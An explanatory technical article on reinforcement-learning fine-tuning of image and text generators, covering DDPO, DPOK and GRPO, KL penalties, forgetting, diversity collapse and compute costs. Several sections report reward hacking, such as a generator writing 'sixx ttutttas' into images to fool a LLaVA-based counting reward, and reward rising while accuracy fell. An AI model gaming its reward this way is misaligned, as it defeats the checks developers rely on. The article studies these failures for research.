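# Catastrophic forgetting and compute costs in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of image and text generators

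## How generators are tuned by reward, and how losses and costs are measured

An image generator or a language model gets most of its abilities from pre-training, in which a neural network learns to imitate an enormous collection of captioned pictures or text. But users want more than imitation, such as a picture with exactly four wolves in it or the right answer to an arithmetic problem. Developers therefore often train the model again to raise a reward, a number that scores each output. This technique comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries different actions and shifts towards those that scored well.

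The gains can be large. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) raised the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, from 63% to 95% on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. But this training can also make a model lose abilities or variety it had before, and it uses a lot of computing because the model has to keep producing new samples to learn from.

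### Denoising and writing as chains of decisions

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. It begins with pure random noise. At each step the network takes in the current noisy picture, the prompt and the step number, and predicts a slightly cleaner picture. The sampler adds a little fresh noise to that prediction, and the result becomes the input to the next step. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used 50 steps per picture, so a sample runs from x₅₀, the noise, down to x₀, the finished image. Each step is a draw from a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on the network's prediction μ, with a width σₜ that the sampler fixes in advance:

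xₜ₋₁ ~ N( μ(xₜ, c, t), σₜ² ), where c is the prompt.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the prompt and the text so far, samples one using these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

Both procedures fit the standard reinforcement-learning framework, the Markov decision process, in which a policy chooses an action in each state and eventually receives a reward. Black and colleagues formulated denoising this way in 2023, as did Fan, Watkins and colleagues, independently, in *DPOK*. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture. The action is the next, slightly cleaner picture, and the policy is the diffusion model. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where a scoring function rates the finished image against the prompt. For a language model, the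 state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The reward again usually comes only at the end.

This way of looking at diffusion solves a practical problem. Reinforcement learning needs to know how probable the model's own output was, and nobody can compute that exactly for a finished picture, since countless noisy paths lead to the same image. A single step is easy. It is a Gaussian with a known centre and width, so its log-probability is just the squared distance between the picture drawn and the picture predicted, divided by −2σₜ², plus a constant. With those step probabilities in hand, the basic policy gradient is:

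gradient of expected reward = average over samples of r(x₀, c) × Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

The term ∇ log p is the direction to move the model's weights to make a given step more likely. The formula adds up these directions over all the steps of a sample and multiplies the sum by the reward r, so a picture that scores 8 counts twice as much as one that scores 4. It also gives every step the same credit, including steps that did not affect the picture's quality.

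The formula is "on-policy", meaning it holds only for samples from the current weights, so a single update makes the old samples out of date. Most implementations still reuse each batch for a few updates. They weight each generation step by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clip that ratio to limit how far a batch can move the model. After those few updates, the model has to generate new samples.

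### Rewards, advantages and the reference model

A program can compute some rewards, for example by measuring the size of a compressed image file, counting giraffes with an object detector, or checking an answer against the known one. When no program can measure the desired quality, developers train a reward model, a separate network that learns from human ratings or comparisons to predict which outputs people prefer. PickScore, for instance, is a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of images generated for the same prompt.

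Raw rewards make a clumsy training signal. If every score is positive, every sample pushes the model towards itself, good and bad alike, and only the differences in push do any useful work. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline and train on what remains, the advantage. In the older method PPO (proximal policy optimization) the baseline comes from a second trained network, typically about as large as the model itself. DeepSeek's researchers did away with that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model generates a group of samples for one prompt, and each sample's advantage is

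A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If a language model answers a maths question four times and only the first answer is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Sample | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. Because of the division, rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce exactly the same advantages as the rewards in the table, so when a reward model's scores are close together, GRPO can amplify differences that are only noise.

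Nothing so far holds the model near its starting point. For that, developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and measure how far the trained model has drifted from it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outputs,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

which is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise. The order matters. Take a reference model that draws a given prompt as a photograph half the time and as a cartoon half the time, and a tuned model that produces cartoons 99% of the time. The divergence of the tuned model from the reference is 0.64. The divergence of the reference from the tuned model is 1.61, and it would grow without limit as photographs vanished altogether, while the 0.64 could never rise above 0.69. Reinforcement-learning methods generally use the tuned model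 as P, because they can then estimate the sum from samples they have already generated. So the common form of the measure charges only a modest, bounded price for dropping one of two equally likely styles.

A KL penalty is this divergence times a coefficient β, subtracted from the reward or, in GRPO, from the training objective. Fan and colleagues use one because training on reward alone may overfit the model to the reward and discount the original model's skill. For diffusion models, they penalise the sum of the divergences at each step, which is an upper bound on the divergence between the distributions of finished images. The penalty is averaged over the training prompts, so it does not measure drift on other kinds of prompt.

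The reference model is easy to confuse with the "old" model in the clipped ratio. The old model is the slightly earlier version of the model being tuned, and it generated the current batch. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) writes that ratio with the reference model, whereas the original Flow-GRPO formula has the old model.

Many of these experiments do not train all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The layer then computes Wx + BAx, and training changes only A and B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, this reduces the number of trainable parameters from 16.8 million to about 262,000. B usually starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original. On GPT-3, which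 has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and memory needs by a factor of three. Deleting the added matrices restores the original model, but while they are in place they can change its output on any prompt, so freezing the original weights does not guarantee that the model keeps its abilities.

### Three kinds of damage

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported that the small neural networks used to model human memory abruptly lost what they had learned when they were taught something new. They called this catastrophic interference. The term "catastrophic forgetting" now describes any model's loss of earlier abilities through further training.

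Researchers test for forgetting by running the same benchmarks before and after training, on tasks that the training did not target. This can reveal losses only in the abilities that the benchmarks test. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, did this with a 120-billion-parameter language model after supervised LoRA training on Welsh, British culture and computer terminal use. The model scored 93.56% before and 94.01% after on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so there was no sign of loss in that subject.

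Reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking, is a different failure, in which the reward keeps rising while the outputs get worse by other measures. Black and colleagues rewarded an image generator for drawing a stated number of animals, as judged by a vision-language model. The generator learned to write the number into the picture, and one image of eight turtles carried the caption "sixx ttutttas". Verma (2026), *What Broke & Why*, a book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors, describes a text model whose reward rose for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell.

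Over-optimisation can show up in a second score that was not used in training. Liu and colleagues trained for GenEval twice, with and without a KL penalty, and reached 0.95 both times. On DeQA, a separate measure of image quality, the original model scored 4.07, the version trained with the penalty 4.01, and the version trained without it 2.77. The second score has to be independent of the reward. When they trained on PickScore without a penalty, the quality measures held up, and they suspect this was because those measures overlap with PickScore.

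That same run did suffer another kind of damage, called diversity collapse. Its pictures converged on a single style, and different random starting points gave nearly identical results for the same prompt. Scores that rate images one at a time can't detect this, since each image may be excellent. Detecting it requires generating several samples per prompt and measuring how different they are, for example with DreamSim, a learned measure of visual similarity. For language models on tasks with checkable answers, a common indirect test is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If the samples become nearly alike, increasing k raises pass@k only a little.

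Liu and colleagues call the collapse a form of reward hacking, and *PAST* (2026) also uses the term for a lack of diversity. This wider usage is common but unhelpful, because it suggests that one check will find both poor image quality and low diversity. The two can occur together, as in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), where training for too long reduced diversity and made colours increasingly saturated. But either can also occur alone, since a model can produce ugly pictures that vary widely or the same attractive picture every time.

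A model can achieve a high reward despite all of this damage. The training reward is an average of individual scores on the training prompts, so it leaves out tasks outside those prompts and any flaws the scoring function misses. It also doesn't encourage variety, since a model can maximize its expected reward by always answering each prompt with its single highest-scoring picture. Without a penalty or some other counterweight, optimizing this reward pushes the model towards diversity collapse.

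### What one training step costs

One step of reward training involves four kinds of work. The model generates samples, called rollouts, and the reward function scores them. The reference model processes the samples so that the trainer can compute the KL penalty. The trainer then computes gradients and updates the weights. Large systems also have to copy the new weights back to the machines that generate samples.

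In language models, generation tends to take the largest share of the time in each training step. *Jet-RL* (2026) explains that a model has to produce text one token at a time, whereas the reward and reference models can read the finished text in a single forward pass. The update needs one forward and one backward pass. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements that put generation at roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of the time per step. In its own runs, which had shorter answers, the share was 49%, rising to 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. *DeepSeekMath* reports sampling 64 answers of up to 1,024 tokens to each question, or up to 65,536 generated tokens per question for one update. A group of answers that all receive the same reward takes as much compute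 to generate as any other group but contributes no reward signal.

The shares measured on language models should not be applied to image models, which divide the work differently. In the Flow-GRPO set-up that *ExploreNet* (2026) describes, one prompt takes 24 rollouts of 25 denoising steps each, or 600 steps and 24 calls to the reward function, whereas generating one picture for a user takes 25 steps. The update can process a whole text sample in one pass, but an image sample needs a separate forward and backward pass for each denoising step used in training, plus a reference pass for each if there is a KL penalty. The update can therefore be slow. *JAGG* (2026) reports that, even with a faster variant of Flow-GRPO, the update alone takes 393 seconds per training step on the image generator QwenImage and 144 seconds on Flux.1-dev.

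The total compute time of a training run is the time per step multiplied by the number of steps and the number of chips. It is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour. GPU-hours are comparable only between similar chips. For language models, researchers can also estimate the number of arithmetic operations from the number of parameters and tokens.

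Supervised fine-tuning on existing data avoids most of this computation. The example outputs already exist, so nothing has to be generated or scored, and the standard method uses no reference model. Only the forward and backward passes that compute the gradient remain. The examples also stay valid as the model changes, so a developer can train on them several times, while on-policy samples become outdated with every update. But a developer who builds the training set by sampling from a model and scoring the results still has to do that computation, though not necessarily again after every update.

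## DPOK: tuning Stable Diffusion with a penalty for drifting

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to tune an image generator on human judgements, using supervised training. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, they generated about 27,000 pictures with the open model Stable Diffusion 1.5, from prompts that asked for objects in a particular colour, number or setting. People marked the pictures as good or bad, and the team trained a reward model to predict these ratings. They then trained the generator on its own pictures, weighting each one by its predicted reward. The tuned model followed prompts better than the original. In half of the comparisons between the two, at least seven of nine raters thought the tuned model's pictures matched the prompt better. But some of its pictures were over-saturated and no longer looked like photographs. It also sometimes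 drew the same object twice, or gave less varied pictures for the same prompt.

An overlapping group of researchers developed DPOK (Diffusion Policy Optimization with KL regularization) in response to these faults. In their slides, Fan and colleagues offer two explanations for them. The training pictures all came from the original model, so they may not have been good or varied enough to learn from. Training on them could also move the tuned model so far from the original that quality suffered. DPOK therefore applies a policy gradient to new samples from the current model and adds a KL penalty for drifting from the original.

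### A penalty on every denoising step

DPOK trains the model to maximise

α × E[ r(x₀, c) ] − β × Σₜ E[ KL( p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ‖ p_ref(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ) ],

where E is an average over samples from the current model, p is the tuned model and p_ref is the reference model. In the main experiments the reward weight α was 10 and the KL weight β was 0.01, so one extra point of reward makes up for 1,000 units of summed divergence.

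Ideally, Fan and colleagues would have penalised the divergence between the two models' finished images. Calculating that divergence requires the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a whole image, and each probability is an integral over all the noisy paths to that image, which nobody can compute.

The proof that the sum over steps is an upper bound on this divergence is short. Suppose an observer has to guess which of the two models made a picture. Seeing the whole path from noise to picture can only help, so the divergence between finished images is at most the divergence between whole paths. The probability of a path is a product of step probabilities, which turns the logarithm of the ratio into a sum with one term per step. The starting noise drops out, because both models draw it from the same distribution. What remains is

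KL(finished images) ≤ KL(whole paths) = Σₜ E[ KL(step t) ].

A small sum therefore guarantees little drift in the finished images for these prompts, but drift may also be small when the sum is large, since two models could produce the same images through different intermediate steps.

Each step is easy to compute because both models draw from a Gaussian of the same width σ. Write d for the distance between the two means. The log-ratio of the two densities at a point x is the squared distance from x to the reference mean, minus the squared distance from x to the tuned mean, all divided by 2σ². For points drawn from the tuned model, the first of these squared distances averages σ² + d² and the other averages σ², so

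KL(step) = d² / (2σ²).

For a single number in the picture with σ = 0.10, if the reference model predicts a mean of 0.50 and the tuned model 0.56, the divergence is 0.06² / (2 × 0.10²) = 0.18. Either doubling the gap between the means or halving σ raises it to 0.72. With a gap of 0.06 and σ = 0.10 at each of 50 steps, the divergence would add up to 9, or a penalty of 0.09 after multiplying by β = 0.01. In a real picture, the squared gaps also add up over thousands of such numbers.

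Liu and colleagues later used the same closed form in Flow-GRPO. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) still describes switching from final images to steps as the usual practice.

DPOK's update leaves out the term in the exact gradient that accounts for how early steps affect later divergence from the reference. Early steps have this effect because they influence which noisy pictures the model receives later. Fan and colleagues dropped the term to save computation, and found that training worked well without it.

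### The same penalty in supervised training

To make the comparison fair, Fan and colleagues also added a KL penalty to supervised training. Because supervised training uses samples from the original model, they took the divergence in the other direction, from the original model to the tuned one. Minimising it amounts to imitating the original model's pictures regardless of their reward.

Fan and colleagues tried two versions. KL-D adds a constant γ to every reward. If two pictures have rewards of 1.0 and 0.1, the better one normally counts ten times as much in training. With γ = 2, the weights become 3.0 and 2.1, so it counts less than one and a half times as much. KL-O penalises the squared distance between the two models' denoising predictions. KL-D did little for visual quality even when γ was large. KL-O reduced the over-saturation, but a large γ also lowered the reward considerably.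 They used KL-O with γ = 2 as the supervised method to compare with DPOK.

The two kinds of training also measure drift on different images. Supervised training compares the models only on noisy versions of a fixed set of pictures. If the tuned model starts to produce garish pictures unlike any in that set, the penalty doesn't account for them. DPOK measures the divergence on the images the current model produces, which is a good reason to expect its penalty to work better against over-saturation.

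The effect on variety is less clear. In principle, the supervised direction should protect variety better than DPOK's, because only the supervised direction grows without limit when a model drops a style altogether. The DPOK experiments measured reward and image quality but not variety.

### One model for each prompt

The main experiment used only four prompts, which asked for a green rabbit, a cat with a dog, four wolves in a park, and a dog on the moon. Fan and colleagues trained a separate model for each prompt, starting from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and training only LoRA weights in its denoising network. The reward came from ImageReward, a model trained on many human judgments of images.

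Each DPOK run generated 20,000 images, ten at a time, and made five updates after every ten, or about 10,000 updates in all. The supervised runs used 20,000 images from the original model and made 8,000 updates. The two methods used the same number of generated images but not the same total computation, since each supervised update used 128 examples and each DPOK update used 32. Fan and colleagues give no GPU-hours, so the size of the difference in computation is unknown.

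Supervised training and DPOK both raised ImageReward on the training prompt, DPOK by more. On a separate aesthetic score, from a network that predicts how attractive people would find a picture, supervised training did worse than DPOK and sometimes worse than the original model. Eight people also compared sets of four pictures that the two tuned models made from the same random seeds, and they preferred DPOK's for both prompt match and image quality. They did not compare DPOK with the original model, so their ratings show that DPOK did less damage than supervised training but not whether it did any.

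Fan and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty on the green rabbit prompt. With the penalty, DPOK reached a high reward and a high aesthetic score. Without it, the model could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. The penalty seems to have limited this reward over-optimisation, though the evidence is one prompt and 50 pictures per model. Black and colleagues used no penalty and reported better scores than DPOK's on the same four prompts. They raise the possibility that a penalty achieves no more than stopping training early would.

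Later experiments support a modest version of the claim. *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning* (2024) measured drift directly in a small test with 300 samples at a time. DPOK's samples stayed close to the original data, while samples from Black and colleagues' method moved far from it. So the penalty limits drift, but choosing its weight is difficult and takes a lot of compute. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used the same per-step bound with a different training method, which sends gradients directly through the reward model. A weight of 10 worked well for the larger model SDXL but broke Stable Diffusion 1.4, which did best at 0.1. Each weight they tried required a separate run of 32 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s.

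A heavier KL penalty does not reliably produce better pictures either. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models*, tuned the image generator Z-Image on four rewards, each with a default and a larger KL weight. The larger weight lowered the DeQA quality score every time, for example from 4.05 to 3.38 when the reward was HPSv2.1, a human-preference score. One likely reason is that the penalty pulls the tuned model towards a reference model that runs without guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt. Z-Image normally relies on guidance, and the original model scores only 3.02 without it.

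### "Four roses" and training on many prompts

Fan and colleagues also used DPOK to correct a mistake the model had picked up in pre-training. Four Roses is a brand of whiskey, and the original model tended to generate whiskey-related pictures for the prompt "Four roses". After training on that prompt, the model drew flowers, and its ImageReward rose from −0.52 to 1.12. The training worked by weakening an association the model had learned. Most users would probably call the result an improvement, but Fan and colleagues do not report whether the tuned model could still draw the whiskey when explicitly prompted to.

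Training a separate model for every prompt is of little practical use, so DPOK also trains on larger sets of prompts. One run used 104 prompts from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, and another used 183 from DrawBench, a set of varied test prompts. Both runs generated 50,000 images. The scores below are averages over 30 images per prompt.

| Training prompts | ImageReward before | ImageReward after | Aesthetic score before | Aesthetic score after |
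|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO (104) | 0.22 | 0.55 | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| DrawBench (183) | 0.13 | 0.58 | 5.31 | 5.35 |

The reward rose clearly and the aesthetic score barely moved. Each prompt got about 480 training images in the MS-COCO run and 270 in the DrawBench run, compared with 20,000 in the single-prompt runs. Fan and colleagues also cut the KL weight to a tenth of its earlier value and trained a second network to predict the reward from a noisy picture, as a baseline for the policy gradient. When they trained on "A dog on the moon" alone, this baseline raised the final ImageReward from 0.86 to 1.51.

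*DPOK* notes that training on many prompts takes longer and needs more tuning and engineering. *PRDP* (2024) went further and claimed that existing reinforcement-learning methods were unstable in large-scale training and therefore could not generalise to complex, unseen prompts. It proposed a different objective and reported the first stable training of this kind on more than 100,000 prompts.

Complex prompts also make the reward less reliable. In Fan and colleagues' check, ImageReward picked the picture that people preferred 86% of the time for prompts about colour, but only 65% for complex prompts from real users. Guessing would give 50%. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) found that over-optimisation occurs particularly when the reward model agrees poorly with human judgement. So the good results on short prompts may not carry over to the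 prompts that people write.

### Whether general ability survived

Fan and colleagues conclude that DPOK achieves high rewards and keeps image quality without over-optimisation. Their experiments can't establish that the model forgot nothing, because the aesthetic scores come from pictures for the training prompts and so can't reveal losses on other subjects. Aesthetic scores can also miss obvious faults. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models trained on a range of reward models, including aesthetic ones, learned to make pictures with visible artefacts that still scored highly.

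The paper does show pictures for a few unseen prompts, and the tuned models handle them well. Those prompts are "A green colored cat", "A cat and a cup", "Four birds in the park" and "A lion on the moon", and each closely resembles a training prompt. The results show that the new skill spread to similar requests, but they give little evidence about portraits, street scenes or oil paintings.

In the earlier supervised study, Lee and colleagues ran a broader test. They used FID, a standard statistic, to measure the distance between generated pictures and real MS-COCO photographs, where lower is better. The original model scored 13.97. Training only on the human-labelled pictures worsened this to 26.59, even though the reward rose from 0.43 to 0.69. Adding unlabelled pictures from the model lowered the FID to 21.02, and adding pre-training data lowered it to 16.76, with a reward of 0.79 in both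 cases. Fan and colleagues did not repeat this test for DPOK, so there is no comparable figure for how much of that damage it avoided.

A proper test would compare the original and tuned models on many subjects unrelated to the training. Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, did this for models fine-tuned on five pictures of a new subject, such as a particular lamp or dog. They ran 10,000 prompts from real users through each model before and after training, with the same random seeds, and measured how much the pictures changed. Many changed noticeably, and some no longer matched the prompt at all.

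A changed picture isn't necessarily worse, so they also tested recognition. A diffusion model can classify a photograph by predicting the added noise for each candidate label and choosing the label that gives the smallest error. DreamBooth, a common customisation method, reduced average accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 81.6% to 75.9%. Across the datasets they tried, some classes lost more than 60 percentage points, and an average over a few prompts would easily miss such uneven losses.

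In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025), fine-tuning a model on one task after another lowered its image alignment scores on earlier tasks by over 16 percentage points. The pictures it generated for those tasks also became much more alike.

Neither study used reinforcement learning, so we cannot use their figures as estimates for DPOK. LoRA and the KL penalty may well have limited the damage, but the penalty applied only to the training prompts. A fair test of the green-rabbit model would need thousands of prompts without rabbits or the colour green, several pictures per prompt to measure variety, and a second set of pictures from the original model to show how much results differ by chance.

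## DDPO: tuning without a penalty, and the bill in generated images

Black and colleagues' method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), uses the same policy gradient as DPOK but omits the penalty for drifting from the original model. The DDPO experiments therefore show how a reward changes an image generator when only the length of training limits the drift.

### Small updates from reused samples

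The simplest version of DDPO generates a batch of pictures, makes one policy-gradient update and throws the batch away. The version that worked best uses a technique from PPO to make several updates from each batch. In each round, the model generated 256 pictures, and the trainer split them into four groups of 64, one per update.

To correct for outdated samples in the later updates, DDPO gives each denoising step an importance weight,

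w = p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / p_old(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c),

where p_old is the model that generated the batch. A weight of 1.02 means that the current model is 2% more likely than the old one to take that step. The correction becomes unreliable when the two models differ a lot, so the trainer maximises a clipped quantity,

min( w × A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where A is the picture's advantage. If the picture is good, the step gets no further push once w rises above 1 + ε. If the picture is bad, the push stops once w falls below 1 − ε.

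The clip range ε is typically 0.1 to 0.2, according to *D2PPO* (2025), which applies PPO to diffusion models that control robots. Black and colleagues needed a range of 0.0001, so training stops pushing on a step once it has become 0.01% more or less likely. The usual range is too loose, probably in part because a picture takes 50 steps and their probability ratios multiply. With ε = 0.2, a path whose steps all reached the upper limit would become about 9,100 times as likely.

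Clipping does not keep the model close to its starting point, because the current model becomes the new p_old at the start of every round. A run of 50,000 images has about 195 rounds, over which small changes in the same direction can add up to a large one.

DDPO also normalises rewards separately for each prompt, subtracting a running mean of that prompt's rewards and dividing by their running standard deviation. Suppose the reward favours small image files, and pictures of snails average 60 kB while pictures of zebras average 100 kB. A 90 kB picture of a zebra is better than the zebra average, but against a common average of 80 kB it would count as a failure, while almost any picture of a snail would count as a success. With separate averages, each picture is compared only with others for the same prompt. GRPO later took the same approach, but with the mean of the current group instead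 of a running mean.

### Comparison with reward-weighted regression

A simpler way to use a reward is to train the model on its own pictures with the ordinary pre-training loss, weighting each picture by its reward. That loss measures how well the network predicts the noise added to a picture. The method resembles the supervised training that Fan and colleagues compared with DPOK. Black and colleagues call it reward-weighted regression (RWR) and tested two versions. In the first, a picture's weight is proportional to exp(β × reward), so with β = 1, a picture that scores one point higher than another counts 2.7 times as much. The second keeps only the pictures that score above a threshold and weights them equally. In both versions, the model generates new pictures and trains on them over several rounds.

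RWR is only loosely justified for diffusion models, and Black and colleagues give two reasons in a blog post. Even with exact likelihoods, weighting them by reward maximises the reward only approximately. The pre-training loss also comes from a bound on the likelihood of the finished image rather than the exact value. DDPO avoids the second problem because it uses the exact likelihood of each denoising step. In their experiments, DDPO reached higher rewards than both versions of RWR on file size (large and small) and aesthetic quality.

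Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025) complicated this explanation in *Advantage Weighted Matching* by proving that DDPO's step likelihood is a form of the pre-training loss, apart from errors from taking finite steps. Pre-training compares the network's prediction with a clean picture, while DDPO compares it with the next picture in the chain, which still contains noise. Both targets lead to the same optimum on average, but the noisy one makes the training signal more erratic.

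The size of this effect depends on the noise schedule. In a flow-matching model, a close relative of the diffusion model, the noisy picture at time t is (1 − t) × picture + t × noise. If the target is a slightly less noisy picture from time s, the variance of the target rises by

κ = (1 − t)² s² / ( t² [ t²(1 − s)² − s²(1 − t)² ] ).

In a schedule of 50 equal steps, κ is about 23 for every number in the picture at the middle step from t = 0.50 to s = 0.48. The variance of the clean target averages at most 1/t², or 4, so the noisy target can have more than six times as much variance.

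Xue and colleagues therefore went back to the pre-training loss and multiplied it by each picture's advantage. This resembles RWR, except that advantages can be negative, so a bad picture pushes the model away from it, whereas in RWR it can only count for little or nothing. Their method matched or beat Flow-GRPO, which builds on DDPO, with a fraction of the compute. Since their method relies on the same kind of bound that Black and colleagues criticised, the bound alone probably doesn't explain why RWR did badly. RWR's lack of negative weights is a plausible alternative explanation, although the two comparisons used different models and rewards.

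### File sizes, line drawings and animals playing chess

Black and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four tasks and trained a separate model for each.

| Task | Reward | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Compressibility | Minus the JPEG file size in kB | 398 animals |
| Incompressibility | The JPEG file size in kB | 398 animals |
| Aesthetic quality | Score from the LAION aesthetic predictor | 45 common animals |
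| Prompt alignment | Similarity between the prompt and a description of the picture | The same 45 animals, each with one of three activities |

File size makes a good first test because captions on the web rarely mention it, so users cannot ask for it in a prompt. The LAION aesthetic predictor is a network trained on people's ratings of pictures. For prompt alignment, the vision-language model LLaVA described each picture, and BERTScore measured how similar the description was to the prompt. The prompts described animals washing dishes, playing chess or riding a bike, which the original model often struggled to draw.

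The effects of training extended well beyond this narrow set of prompts. The aesthetic model applied its new style to animals outside the training list and, to a lesser degree, to everyday objects. The alignment model got better at unseen animals and activities, and at new combinations of the two. Black and colleagues compare this with how language models trained to follow instructions in English also improve in other languages.

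Changes that nobody asked for can spread in the same way. As training on prompt alignment continued, the pictures became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing human activities appear mostly in cartoons in the pre-training data, so moving towards that style was an easy way to match the prompt. The reward did not discourage this, since LLaVA can recognise a bear washing dishes in a cartoon as well as in a photograph. The model may have lost some of its ability to produce photographs, or it may only have begun to produce cartoons by default. Prompts that explicitly request a photograph would help to distinguish these possibilities.

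On the aesthetic task, the tuned model also developed an unintended style. The blog post shows that it tended to produce minimalist black-and-white line drawings, which Black and colleagues first took as a sign of what the LAION predictor scores highly. In a footnote, they admit that their scoring model was not working correctly because of a problem involving Google's TPU chips (processors built for neural networks), number formats and the image encoder. DDPO had therefore optimised a faulty score, so the drawings are poor evidence of what the predictor scores highly when it runs correctly, let alone of what people prefer.

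### Noise, captions and hand-picked checkpoints

On every task, training for long enough destroyed any meaningful content in the pictures. The clearest case is incompressibility, where the animals turned into high-frequency noise. JPEG saves space by storing smooth areas in few bytes and discarding fine detail, so random speckle makes a very large file. Noise is therefore close to the best solution to the task the developers set, and the model was not exploiting a flaw in the reward.

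The counting task, which produced the caption "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, failed for a different reason. LLaVA is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which writing inside a picture overrides what the picture shows. DDPO training exploited this weakness, though it wasn't designed to. Because the reward was a poor measure of the goal, more training made the model slightly better at spelling numbers instead of better at drawing the right number of animals.

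Both are cases of reward over-optimisation. A more accurate scoring function would have helped with the turtles, because their reward was learned and therefore inexact, but not with the noise, because file size is measured exactly. To prevent the noise, the developers would have had to change the goal, for instance by adding a second reward for recognisable animals, or limit how far training could move the model.

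Black and colleagues did neither. For each method, they looked through the saved versions of the model and picked the last one before the pictures noticeably degraded, then used it for the paper's sample images. This is a reasonable way to show what a method can do, but it makes the training look safer than it was. A developer using the same method with a new reward has to decide when to stop by looking at the pictures or at a second score. Black and colleagues say there is no general-purpose method for preventing over-optimisation.

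Even a carefully chosen stopping point can come too late. In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 40 animal prompts and the aesthetic reward. They used the last version of the model before over-optimisation and averaged results over three training runs.

| Measure | Original model | After DDPO |
|---|---|---|
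| Aesthetic score (the reward) | 5.40 | 6.83 |
| ImageReward | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Diversity across all samples | 0.65 | 0.48 |

ImageReward, which partly reflects how well a picture matches its prompt, fell by 0.63 on average. The standard deviation across the three runs was 1.01, so the loss varied widely from run to run. The diversity measure also fell. Because it compares pictures of different animals as well as pictures for the same prompt, its fall shows that the model's pictures became more alike overall. The sample pictures do have repetitive backgrounds.

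*A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) measured how much the pictures for a single prompt varied after training on the aesthetic task, using prompts for a hippopotamus, an octopus, a snail and a cheetah. The model trained with PPO, which DDPO's better version follows closely, had the least varied pictures for all four animals. The rival method, LOOP, generates several pictures per prompt and compares each with the average of the others. With four pictures per prompt, it achieved a higher reward and more variety than PPO, so a higher reward does not have to reduce variety, at least on these four prompts. Still, *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) describes collapse onto a narrow set of high-reward images as a common result of this family of methods, including DPOK with its penalty.

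### DDPO against DPOK

Comparing DDPO with DPOK may not show how much a KL penalty helps. Black and colleagues trained DDPO on DPOK's four prompts, with ImageReward as the reward and the aesthetic score as a check. DDPO scored better overall, but on one of the four prompts the aesthetic score had dropped by 25,000 reward queries, each of which scores one image.

That budget is close to the 20,000 pictures that DPOK generated for each prompt. The other three prompts showed no such fall, even without a penalty. This suggests that small updates and an early stop can be enough to protect this particular score over a short run. They were not enough for the fourth prompt, and the method gives no way to tell in advance which prompt will be affected.

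The comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalty, because DDPO and DPOK also differ in other ways, such as how they normalise rewards and how many updates they make. DPOK made about 10,000 updates per prompt, while DDPO, at four updates for every 256 images, would make about 390 in 25,000 queries. The green-rabbit test by Fan and colleagues isolates that effect better, because they changed only the penalty.

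### Fifty thousand pictures

Black and colleagues report that DDPO took about four hours to reach 50,000 pictures. Each picture takes 50 denoising steps. The sampler uses guidance, so at each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them. One picture therefore takes 100 network evaluations, and 50,000 pictures take 5 million, not counting the computation of gradients.

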